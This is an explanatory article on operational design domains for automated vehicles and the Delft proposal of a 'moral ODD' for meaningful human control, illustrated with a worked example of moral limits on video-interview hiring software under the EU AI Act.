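# Moral operational design domains: specifying the ethical conditions under which an AI system may act

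## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the makers of an automated system intend it to work. The term comes from the car industry. A system designed for motorway traffic jams may not be able to handle a mountain pass in snow, so its ODD specifies the roads, maximum speed and weather it is meant for. Engineers test the vehicle against the domain, authorities approve it for the domain, and onboard software checks during the journey whether conditions still match it. Builders of ships, trains and farm machines have adopted the idea. In 2021, researchers at Delft University of Technology proposed a moral ODD, which would also state the values and norms that determine where a system ought to operate.

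Most of the field takes its definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels. The April 2021 edition defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically ...", where a feature is a single function, such as parking. These conditions include, but are not limited to, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road characteristics that the system needs to be present or absent. One example is a driverless vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that collects parts at a sea port and carries them along one fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. The International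 Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which has the status "to be revised", so the wording may change.

The six levels, numbered 0 to 5, describe how driving is divided between the human and the system. Up to Level 2, a human drives with help. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the steering, braking and watching of the road while it is engaged, and the ODD starts to determine when a human has to take over. A Level 3 system will engage only inside its ODD. When it calculates that the vehicle is about to leave the ODD, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person in the driver's seat, who had no duty to supervise until then, must take over. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to do so. If a system limited to motorways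 reaches the end of the motorway while the passenger is asleep, it stops the vehicle by itself. A Level 5 system has no ODD and would have to cope with every road and all weather in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, though it could still pull over in a white-out or at a flooded road.

The manufacturer sets both the level and the domain. SAE International treats the limits as mainly technological, but a footnote allows other reasons, including revenue potential and risk management. An ODD has therefore never reflected technical ability alone. However, limits set for such non-technical reasons do not disqualify a system from Level 5. A system that can drive anywhere is still Level 5 if its manufacturer confines it to the United States because of Canadian or Mexican law.

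German Level 3 cars show how narrow a real domain can be. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), until recently these systems worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95 km/h. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that regularly switched off. BMW is now removing its version from the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from the S-Class and EQS. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active, which gives it a reason to keep the domain narrow, but customers pay for the same sensors either way and want to use them in more conditions.

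### The domain as a set of combinations

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE International never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", and that its definition does not relate the ODD to any larger whole. The remedy is some elementary set theory. Start with a list of attributes of the surroundings, A₁ to Aₙ, and give each one a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The *operational domain* is every combination of those values:

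OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD is the set of these combinations that satisfy a written specification. The current operating conditions, which Shakeri calls the current operational domain, are a single combination, made up of the attributes' present values. Monitoring an ODD means repeatedly checking whether the current combination is in that set.

Take three attributes, with figures invented for the purpose. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural. Speed can lie anywhere from 0 to 250 km/h, and rain anywhere from 0 to 100 millimetres per hour. The specification reads:

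(road type = motorway) and (speed ≤ 60 km/h) and (rain ≤ 2 mm/h)

A car on a motorway at 50 km/h in a drizzle of 0.5 mm/h is at the point (motorway, 50, 0.5). All three statements are true there, so the car is inside the domain. If the drizzle turns into a downpour of 6 mm/h, the point becomes (motorway, 50, 6) and the statement about rain is false. The car is then outside the domain, even though its road and speed haven't changed, because all three statements must be true.

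The notation doesn't distinguish limits on the system's own behaviour from limits on conditions in the world. The system can keep to the first kind by changing what it does. For example, a car that has reached 65 km/h can brake to return to the domain. When a condition in the world changes, such as when it starts to rain, the system can only notice the change and react.

The limits that define the subset can also depend on one another. A manufacturer may want to allow 60 km/h on a dry road but only 40 km/h on a wet one. Shakeri builds specifications by combining single statements with "not" and "and", which is enough to express the wet-road limit as not (rain > 0 and speed > 40). The scheme does not yet cover timing, such as how long a condition may fail before the failure counts.

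Even a simple boundary can be written down incorrectly. Shakeri describes, in ordinary English, a system for motorways without pedestrians "up to speed of 60 km/h", then translates the speed limit as speed < 60. A car travelling at exactly 60 km/h satisfies the sentence but not the formula. The error is harmless, but it occurs in a paper about removing ambiguity from ODDs, and it concerns a quantity that every car measures.

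The monitor can test exactly whether a given set of conditions falls within the domain, but it has to estimate the current conditions from sensor data. A vehicle may have no sensor at all for some attributes, such as smoke in the air. Shakeri notes that techniques for measuring current conditions remain largely unstandardised, down to whether software should treat an object on the road as a point or give it a radius.

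### Which attributes to list, and what an omission means

None of this helps a manufacturer decide what to put on the list. For that there is ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known by its number, ISO 34503, which lays down how to classify operating conditions and in what format to define an ODD with them. It applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4. At the top of the hierarchy are three groups:

- *Scenery* covers the things that stay put. The ISO text divides it into zones, such as school areas, and the drivable area, with its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface, among other elements.
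- *Environment* covers weather and light, and also things like dust in the air and the quality of the data connection.
- *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

The example above takes one attribute from each category: road type is scenery, rain is environment, and speed is a dynamic element. Engineers usually call such a scheme an ODD taxonomy. Shakeri considers that name a mistake because the scheme classifies the attributes of the whole operational domain, while each ODD is a selection that belongs to one particular system. A committee can agree on a vocabulary for everybody, but someone still has to decide which values to allow for each system. The vocabulary also does not specify how to detect those values, since the scope statement of the draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), excludes monitoring requirements.

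No list is complete, so a specification also needs a rule for whatever its writer left out. ASAM, an association that develops standards for automation and measuring systems, publishes OpenODD, a modelling approach that puts ODDs into formats computers can read. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025), which adapts ODDs to farm machines, describes OpenODD's two modes. A *restrictive* definition excludes anything the specification does not mention, while a *permissive* one includes it. The writer can choose one mode for the whole specification or set it separately for each attribute.

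The three-attribute example does not mention fog. On a permissive reading, the car may drive in fog of any density as long as it is on a motorway, its speed is low enough and conditions are fairly dry. On a restrictive reading, any fog puts the car outside its domain. A permissive specification allows the vehicle into conditions nobody considered, and the mistake may stay unnoticed until something goes wrong. If the specification is too restrictive, the vehicle is kept out of conditions it could have handled, but the owner notices at once because the system keeps switching off. The restrictive reading seems the better default for a machine that can injure people, but it works only if the vehicle can recognise unlisted conditions. A car that cannot detect fog will keep driving in it, whatever the document specifies.

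### Leaving the domain

An *ODD exit* is the moment at which current conditions stop satisfying the ODD. In practice, the boundary has some tolerance that a list of attributes and values does not show. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by using its map and the car in front. It issues a request to intervene only later, when the lines fade for longer. The system's own software classifies the brief lapse as not being an exit.

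The *fallback* is the response of the human or the system after an exit from the ODD, or after a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably. At Level 3 the human performs it, often by continuing to drive. At Level 4 the system performs it and aims for a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The vehicle can stop on the hard shoulder, return to the depot, or stop in its lane. During the fallback it may be outside its ODD for a time, operating in conditions that nobody designed it for. The definition of a minimal risk condition mentions only the risk of a crash, but a stationary car can do other kinds of harm, for instance by blocking an ambulance, and some fallbacks have injured people. SAE International's document is not legally binding, but governments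 are writing the same concepts into law. China released a mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 in August 2026, effective 1 July 2027, with requirements for triggering and executing minimum-risk strategies, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

### Meaningful human control

A car can stay inside its ODD and still do something that no responsible person would want. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, provides terms for describing this problem. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans must keep such control but few could explain what it involved. The paper starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people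 control what they do if they act from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. It adapts this theory into two conditions for machines. *Tracking* requires that the system's behaviour respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. *Tracing* requires that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

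Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly, so a fully automatic system might meet both. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing why, is "in the loop" but has no meaningful control. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car from the earlier example, which is doing 50 km/h in a drizzle. If the car just holds its lane, it is within its ODD but fails tracking, because it does not respond to an obvious reason to move over. Tracing is also in doubt if the person in the driver's seat has never learned that the system disengages in heavy rain, and the engineers assumed the dealer would explain it. A clearly written ODD helps with tracing because it gives people something definite to know. It helps much less with tracking, because a list of roads, speeds and weather contains no reasons for acting.

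Any limit on where a system may act, physical or moral, raises four questions: how people write the limit down, how the system or anyone else detects that the system has crossed it, what enforces it, and what happens when the system has to stop or hand over. For rain on a motorway, the limit is a figure in millimetres per hour, a sensor detects the rain, software prevents the system from engaging, and the system hands over to a driver or stops on the hard shoulder. A hiring tool or a weapon needs answers to the same questions, but a sensor will often be no help in detecting that it has crossed a limit.

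## The Delft proposal: what a system can do and what it ought to do

Tracking and tracing describe what meaningful human control requires, but an engineer can't build a system from them. They leave open, for example, whose reasons count and whether a machine has to recognise a moral reason as such. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to answer such questions. Its thirteen authors, all at Delft University of Technology, came from engineering, computer science, philosophy of technology, ethnography and design. One of them, Jeroen van den Hoven, had helped to formulate tracking and tracing. Two others, David Abbink and Geert-Jan Houben, discussed the work in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), where Abbink recalled that five postdocs met every week in open forums and that the paper took three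 years.

The group worked backwards. They took the goal (meaningful human control) and its two conditions as given, brainstormed about what might bring them about, and grouped the ideas into four properties that a system should have:

1. The system has an explicit moral ODD, and the AI keeps within its boundaries.
2. The humans and the AI have compatible representations of the system and its surroundings, including each other's abilities and limits.
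3. The relevant humans have enough ability and authority to control the system to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The paper is conceptual and tests no system. It illustrates the properties with two invented scenarios, one about a car and one about a program that scores job applicants from video interviews. The car can complete whole trips by itself, and its manufacturer advertises this, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The authors call the car "conditionally automated", which is SAE International's name for Level 3. This error matters in a paper about responsibility, because a Level 3 driver has no duty to supervise.

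### Why a technical domain was not enough

An ordinary ODD marks out the situations that the automation can manage safely, and outside them a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues thought this division of responsibility useful enough to extend to AI systems in general. They objected that engineers define ODDs in technical terms and mostly want to enlarge them, without considering the wider consequences for society. To meet the tracking condition, a designer also needs to know who the relevant people are, what moral reasons they have and in which circumstances those reasons apply.

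A moral ODD therefore has two parts: what the system *can* do, and what it *ought* to do. The "can" part covers the abilities of the human as well as those of the AI. The system should stay within both boundaries at once. In the set notation from the previous section, which the paper itself doesn't use, this is an intersection:

moral ODD = C ∩ O

C contains the situations that the human and the AI can handle together, and O contains those in which they ought to operate. The Delft proposal describes the moral ODD as a "larger design space" than the technical one. The designer has more to consider, but adding conditions can only shrink the set of permitted situations or leave it unchanged.

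Suppose a driverless car can safely handle a narrow residential street at 30 km/h, and a route planner starts sending hundreds of such cars down it every day to avoid a queue on the main road. Each car is within its technical ODD, but residents still have good reasons to object, and those reasons would have to appear in O.

The paper uses a hammer as its example. A person can use a hammer to drive in nails or to injure somebody, but ought to use it only for the nails. Nobody needs a document to know this, and the user is responsible for misuse unless the hammer is faulty, for instance if its head flies off. With an AI system, responsibility is often much harder to assign and people may not know what counts as misuse, so the paper proposes putting the limit in writing.

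"Ought to" is a little strong for this example, since the owner is allowed to hammer nails but has no duty to. A list of permitted situations specifies when a system must stay switched off, but it doesn't cover when switching off would be wrong, such as halfway through taking a patient to hospital. To cover those cases, the document would also need to list situations in which the system must continue.

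### Writing the domain down

The first practical requirement is an explicit definition. Designers start with an *ontology*, a structured description of the kinds of things in the system's environment and how they relate. Software engineers already build ontologies for programs that adapt to their surroundings, such as a phone app that behaves differently at work and at home. For a car, the ontology includes *material* elements (road layout, obstacles, road users, weather) and *relational* elements (how the driver interacts with the vehicle, and how the vehicle is likely to interact with pedestrians).

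Designers then add the moral reasons. They have to find out which reasons matter in the setting, what each one means there, and what it assumes and implies about how the system operates. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest reviewing the literature and past cases, holding interviews and workshops, and systematically coding people's answers by the values they express, possibly using language-processing software. For the car, they mention safety, shorter journeys and more independence for older people. They give a separate list for the hiring scenario, where employers and applicants want different things. Because reasons and stakeholders can conflict, the researchers ask for an inclusive process and careful communication of the result.

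These methods produce a list of values, which still has to be turned into a boundary. "Reduce travel time" is a reason for having automated cars, but it does not determine which streets they may use. In the residential street example, somebody would have to turn the residents' objection into a condition that a car or a route planner can check, perhaps a maximum number of automated vehicles per hour. They would also have to decide how much delay on the main road to accept in order to keep the street quiet. The paper gives no procedure for either step and contains no complete moral ODD for the car or the hiring program.

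An ODD can express some moral limits in its existing format. ISO's classification of operating conditions, for example, already lists school areas as a type of zone. A manufacturer may exclude them because its sensors do not reliably detect small children or because parents do not want the cars there, and the ODD entry would look the same in either case. An ordinary ODD does not record the reason, but the reason matters when circumstances change. Better sensors would solve the detection problem without addressing the parents' objection.

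### Keeping the system inside

The second requirement is that the AI have concrete ways to keep the system within the boundaries. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow these mainly from cars and aircraft, with different techniques for different kinds of element.

For material limits, one option is *geofencing*, which sets a boundary on a digital map. The software repeatedly compares the vehicle's position with the boundary and intervenes before the vehicle reaches it. In an invented example, a drone flies at 15 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, so its braking distance is 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres. If the software needs a second to respond, the drone covers another 15 metres, and if the position reading may be off by 5 metres, the software has to start responding 57.5 metres before the boundary. Geofencing works because position, speed and error are all numbers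 that a short calculation can combine into a safe margin.

Another technique for material limits is risk-based path planning, which researchers have developed for unmanned aircraft over populated areas. The planner gives each patch of ground a risk value, for example according to how many people are there, and looks for the route with the lowest total. A direct route over four busy patches with a risk of 5 each scores 20. A detour over nine quiet patches with a risk of 1 each scores 9, so the aircraft takes the detour. Unlike a geofence, which bans an area outright, this method can compare routes when none of them is free of risk, but it depends on someone having put a number on the risk in advance.

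The model for relational limits is *flight-envelope protection*. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, loads and angles at which it can fly safely. If the nose is too high and the speed too low, the wings no longer produce enough lift. In an aircraft with envelope protection, the pilot's commands go to a computer, which calculates whether they would take the aircraft past a limit. If they would, the computer carries them out only as far as the limit allows. Engineers have adopted the same approach for unmanned aircraft, and the Delft group would like to make it a general design pattern. A delivery robot could, for example, be built not to come within a metre of a pedestrian, whatever commands it received from its route planner or operator.

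Geofencing and envelope protection both need a quantity to measure, a limit in the same units, a model that predicts how an action will change the quantity, and a safe action to fall back on. No instrument measures the independence of older people, one of the proposal's examples, and no accepted figure marks the point at which a car has compromised it. A single trip has a tiny effect, which may only show after months. Stopping the car, the usual safe action, would leave an older passenger stranded. Safety is easier because crashes and distances can be measured, but the limit still depends on how much risk people are prepared to accept.

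Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral constraints are arguably the hardest to enforce. They mention probabilistic guarantees, which keep the chance of a bad outcome below a set level, but warn that these may not hold in real applications.

The paper has less on how to detect that a system has left its moral domain. The closest it comes is in its discussion of human and machine abilities, which recommends methods for detecting *concept drift*, a change in the relation between a system's input data and the result it is supposed to predict. These methods could flag an unfamiliar situation even if it is morally harmless. They might also miss a hiring program that discriminates in the same way every month, because nothing has changed.

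### How the domain is supposed to support human control

A clear moral ODD should support tracing by making users, designers and developers aware of the moral implications of what the system does and of their own responsibility for it. If the AI also stays within the domain, the system should more closely follow human ideas of what is morally appropriate, which supports tracking.

The argument about tracing is stronger than the one about tracking. Someone who has read that a car should not operate in certain places can't easily claim later that nobody had thought about it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A system's behaviour should likewise vary with the relevant moral reasons. But a written domain contains only the reasons that its writers collected before the system went into service. If a funeral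 procession is moving slowly along a permitted road, a car can follow the document exactly and still fail to respond to an obvious reason to wait.

The other three properties make up for some of this. The shared representations in the second property should include the reasons identified in the moral ODD, and both humans and AI should update them as the reasons change. Under the third property, the people responsible should be able to bring the system back when it goes outside its domain, and not simply be there to take the blame. To achieve this, designers should make sure that a person's ability to control the system is at least as great as their authority over it, and that their authority is at least as great as their responsibility. For example, a driver who may take the wheel at any time, but has stopped paying attention after an hour of doing nothing, has the authority to control the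 car but lacks the ability.

The fourth property requires a record of the human decisions behind the system's actions, and explanations that remind people of their own duties. In one example, a car that recognises an accident and pulls off the road should then remind the driver to help any victims. The moral domain here includes what the driver ought to do as well as instructions to the machine.

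### Blurred boundaries

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for an explicit domain with boundaries that the AI adheres to, but they concede that the boundaries will remain blurred because moral elements cannot be quantified and people disagree about them. They say that judging whether a system has stayed inside takes deliberation about the AI, the people and their social, legal and physical environment, rather than a binary check. Humans, not the AI, should decide if and when the system may deviate from the domain, and they can also decide not to use AI in a given context at all.

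This is a large concession for something modelled on the ODD. The ordinary version is useful to engineers largely because a monitor can check several times a second whether its conditions hold. This kind of deliberation may be possible for a hiring program, where an employer can suspend the process for a week. For a car at 100 km/h, people have to do nearly all of the deliberating beforehand and turn the results into ordinary checkable conditions. Doing so may lose so much that the boundary is no longer a moral one, an objection discussed later.

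The Delft proposal treats all four properties as matters of degree. On this account, a system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short. Even full control would not guarantee good behaviour, because people can knowingly design and run a system for unethical purposes. If an owner used a car to harass a neighbour, for example, the car could track the owner's reasons perfectly, and it would be clear who was to blame.

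### Where a system operates and how it acts there

The proposal conflates limits on where a system may operate with limits on how it should behave. The abstract refers to a "domain of morally loaded situations within which the system ought to operate", which limits where the system is active, including the time and circumstances as well as the place. Elsewhere the moral ODD also covers behaviour, as in the phrase morally appropriate "domain and mode of operation". According to the caption of the moral ODD diagram, the system should also act in line with the moral reasons of the relevant stakeholders. The hammer example likewise concerns what a person does with the tool rather than where the tool is.

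Limits on where a system operates call for different responses from limits on how it acts. When a car reaches a street that it ought not to use, it should turn away, hand over control or stop. When an ambulance comes up behind it on a permitted road, it should move aside and carry on. If the car treated the ambulance as an exit from the domain, it might stop in the ambulance's path. Geofencing suits the first kind of limit, and envelope protection suits the second. The paper uses both techniques but discusses them under a different division, between material and relational elements.

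*Automated Vehicles* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023), a white paper from the same university and the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, separates the two more clearly. It arranges human influence on a car from *distal*, meaning far from the moment of driving, to *proximal*, meaning close to it. The ODD and legislation are at the distal end. The way the vehicle optimises or restricts its own control functions is closer to operation. For instance, its designers could issue an update that makes it drive more slowly and leave more room around other traffic. In this arrangement, an ordinary ODD can remain a limit on where the car drives, while the reasons that govern its conduct are treated separately.

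### What later work did with the moral ODD

In the interview with TU Delft, Abbink described the moral ODD mainly as a division of labour between human and machine, whereas in the 2021 paper it concerned where and how the system ought to operate. His example was a car that drives itself on the motorway until something unexpected happens, such as a motorcyclist suddenly crossing in front, and the human has to take over. He said that the situations requiring a takeover can be used to define the boundaries of the moral ODD, which then shows what the human and the machine are each responsible for.

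His example also shows how hard it is to make that division. If the motorcyclist appears suddenly, the driver may have no time to react, and Abbink says in the same interview that nobody should hold drivers responsible when they lack the time to regain control. The interview begins with such a case, the death of Jeremy Banner in Florida in 2019, when his Tesla drove under a semi-trailer ten seconds after he had switched on its Autopilot. A domain that assigns the emergency to the human would repeat the arrangement that Abbink calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the machine does what it can and the user has to sort out the rest. Abbink admitted that researchers had not yet translated the four properties into practical system design.

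*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest later use of the term. It proposes that a system should track the reasons humans have set while it is inside its moral ODD, and that control and responsibility should be properly transferred to humans when it leaves. This brings the concept closer to the ordinary ODD, where an exit is followed by a handover.

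In their experiment, 24 people in a driving simulator overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed speed of 50 km/h. In each automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the automation gave way once the driver pushed hard enough. Drivers reacted faster in the first mode. With both modes combined, the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. The participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from the student and research community in Delft, so George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method.

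The experiment provides evidence about the second, third and fourth properties but not about the first, the moral ODD. The study was about the interaction between driver and automation, so the researchers gave both modes the same moral ODD and asked no questions about it. They also left out requests to take over. A car heading for a motorcyclist seems a plausible case of leaving a moral ODD, but the system did not hand over control in the way their account calls for, and the driver had to notice the problem unaided.

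Calvert's 2025 preprint, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, does not mention the moral ODD or cite the 2021 paper, though it shares the aim of making meaningful human control usable for any autonomous system. It derives nine principles from earlier work, including tracking, tracing, broad stakeholder involvement and redundancy, and arranges the people and organisations around a system by how far they are from its operation. It mentions the ODD once, as part of the documentation that lets outsiders scrutinise a system.

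Other parts of this framework serve the purpose of a moral boundary. Governments and regulators set conditions on how people may use the technology, and pressure from society can lead them to change those conditions. For a diagnostic AI, Calvert suggests that physicians approve a diagnosis before treatment and that the system alert them when its confidence is low. The alert resembles an ODD exit, but it depends on the system's estimate of its own reliability, not on any moral fact about the patient. Calvert leaves the designers of each system to define and validate the reasons it should track, so the hardest part of specifying a moral ODD remains unfinished. The framework would be incomplete if the Delft group were right that an explicit moral domain is necessary, but Calvert does not argue for or against that claim.

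In a second paper from 2025, *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, Calvert and Zgonnikov recommend continuous assessment of both driver and vehicle, dynamic safety certification, clear fail-safes and better communication between regulators and manufacturers. Continuous assessment of a moral domain would help with the problem of the thermometer, because authorities could revise the limits as new reasons came to light instead of approving them once.

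Other researchers put the reasons into the software that chooses a manoeuvre. According to *CARE Drive* (2026), a paper on AI models that interpret images and text for automated driving, Suryana and colleagues did this in 2025 by defining the relevant people and their reasons and building them into formal decision-making. This approach can weigh reasons against one another while the car is moving, which a fixed boundary cannot do, but it does not settle whether the car should be on that road. A Delft dissertation on the same approach, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, still describes the technical side of meaningful human control in automated driving as underdeveloped.

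## Hiring by video interview: a moral domain for software

In the hiring scenario of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, applicants record themselves answering questions that the employer wrote in advance. Software then scores each recording by correlating facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice with traits such as creativity, willingness to learn and conscientiousness. It was trained on video interviews with the employer's current staff, paired with their annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a passing score, and the software lists the applicants who advance to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer receive an explanation. The employer likes the system because it costs less than extra screening staff and because it expects software to discriminate less than people do.

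A technical ODD for this software would list only a working microphone, enough light, and a language the software can process. Nearly all the objections people might raise concern what the system ought to do.

### A domain written out

The following example of a moral ODD is for an imaginary bank recruiting staff for its telephone helpline. Another employer could reasonably choose different limits.

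| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Helpline adviser, with a written description of competence that staff and past applicants have checked | Any other job, including team leader | Everyone should mean the same thing by "competence" |
| Input | Transcript of the answers | Face, tone of voice, clothes, the room | Applicants should control how they present themselves |
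| Applicant | Adults who know that software will score them and have agreed to it | Anyone who asks for a human, or whose speech the software transcribes badly | Applicants should get a fair hearing |
| Use of the score | Sending people above the passing score to the next round | Rejecting anyone before a recruiter has read the transcript; any use after hiring | A person should answer for each rejection |
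| Results | Each group's pass rate is at least 80% of the highest group's, counted over at least 100 applicants per group | Any lower ratio | The employer wants less discrimination |

Some of these reasons come from the Delft paper. For employers, it mentions reducing discrimination and attracting more applicants, and for applicants, autonomy over how they represent themselves. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that the meaning of soft skills such as teamwork shifts and can be disputed, so applicants, employers and software need to agree on it for each job. They also think that a lack of feedback makes it much harder for applicants to represent themselves, so the bank should explain each score in terms of what the applicant said and what the job requires.

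The limit on inputs removes much of what the scenario's software does, because people have much less control over their facial expressions while they think than over their words. The limit on uses creates a lot of work for the bank. If 600 people apply and 400 fall below the passing score, reading those 400 transcripts at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, and the bank bought the software to avoid this kind of work. Reading only a sample would take less time, but the software alone would then reject everybody outside the sample. Somebody at the bank has to decide how much staff time to spend on human review.

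Some exits from this domain affect a single person. When an applicant opts out or the transcript is poor, a recruiter takes over that application and the software continues scoring the others. Other exits end automatic scoring for the whole vacancy, for example if the bank rewrites the job description, the vendor changes the model, or the ratio of pass rates falls below 80%. The bank then stops sending rejections, and recruiters reread every application in the current round. This pause is the closest equivalent to a car's minimal risk condition, but it makes applicants wait, and some need an answer soon.

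The software can detect an opt-out or a low transcription score by itself, but it is much harder to detect whether recruiters read the transcripts. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that a manager may merely sign off the software's recommendations. A log showing that somebody approved 40 rejections in ten minutes would reveal the problem, but only if another person checked the log.

### Intended purpose and the ban on inferring emotions

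The European Union's AI Act also sets boundaries on use, based on a system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The maker defines the intended purpose, as it does an ODD. However, under the Act, sales material and public statements count as well as the instructions and technical documentation, so a vendor cannot state a narrow purpose in the manual and advertise a wide one. The term suits a product sold for one job better than a model that people can use for almost anything.

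The intended purpose helps to determine which duties apply. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, for which providers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, among other duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers.

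Some uses are illegal whatever precautions the provider takes. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The workplace ban was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that violating the Act's bans can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also describes supervision as highly fragmented.

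An applicant doesn't work for the employer yet, so there is some doubt about whether the word "workplace" covers hiring. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it to include candidates during selection, on the grounds that the imbalance of power and the intrusion can already exist at that stage. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

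The same software can be legal or illegal depending on whom it analyses and who sees the result. In the Commission's examples, a call centre may not track anger in its employees' voices, but the ban does not cover its customers' voices. It may also use emotion recognition to train employees if the results do not reach human resources staff and cannot affect the employment relationship. These limits are like those in the bank's row on the use of scores. An inspector could not tell from the recording whether the software was within them and would have to find out where the results went.

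The software in the Delft scenario is a borderline case under the ban. Read literally, the ban allows a system to infer creativity and conscientiousness from a face, because they are traits rather than emotions. But the European Commission wants "emotions" read broadly, and it warns providers not to avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. It also reads the ban as covering intentions, and willingness to learn is arguably an intention.

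Whether the ban applies also depends on how the software produces its score. The Commission considers it emotion recognition to conclude that a person is happy, but not to observe that they are smiling. A model that converts smiles into a creativity score may never label anybody happy, but it may have learned to reward signs of enthusiasm that were common among highly rated staff. Nobody in the scenario can explain the scores, so it would be hard to prove whether the model infers emotions. A system that analysed only the written transcript would be less likely to fall under the ban, which covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and ways of typing. It would still be high-risk because it is recruitment software.

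The Act's preamble gives two kinds of reasons for the ban. The first is that the technology may not work, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. The second is that it can discriminate and intrude on privacy, dignity and freedom of thought, particularly where one side has power over the other. In the terms of the moral ODD, the first concerns what the system can do and the second what it ought to do. More accurate software would weaken the first objection but might make the intrusion worse.

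HireVue, an American company that sells video interviews, announced in January 2021, before the ban existed, that it had removed facial analysis from its assessments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue said that visual analysis no longer added much to what its software could predict from applicants' language. This reason is about performance, so it would no longer apply if facial analysis became more useful.

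### A crossing that no single decision shows

The bank's limit on results works differently from the other four. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software passes 48 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 0.48 and 0.30, and their ratio is

0.30 ÷ 0.48 = 0.625

The bank took its 80% limit from the *four-fifths rule*, which American agencies have used since 1978. They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.625 is well below 0.8. Because 48 men passed, at least 39 women would have had to pass to meet the limit.

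Chance is an unlikely explanation. If men and women were equally likely to pass, a gap this large would occur in only about one round in a hundred. The ratio is much less reliable in small groups. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women pass, the ratio is even lower, at 0.6, but a gap like that often arises by chance, and one more successful woman would raise the ratio to 0.8. The bank therefore counts at least 100 people in each group.

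One of the 70 women who did not pass scored 61 and needed 65. A man with 61 would also have failed. The software had no record of her sex, the job was right, and the transcript was accurate. A monitor that compared her case with the bank's other limits would find nothing wrong, and the same could be true of the other 69. A ratio of pass rates is a property of the whole group of decisions, so no check on one decision can detect that it has crossed a limit. Some discrimination does show in a single decision, for instance when software deducts points because an applicant mentions a women's football team.

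This makes both detection and fallback harder than on the road. A car can respond to rain on a motorway before anything goes wrong, but by the time the bank's monitor issues an alert, the software has already scored the people whose results make up the ratio. The bank therefore has to review earlier applications as well as stop new ones. The monitor also needs data on applicants' sex or ethnicity, which the scoring model should not receive and which some applicants may prefer not to give.

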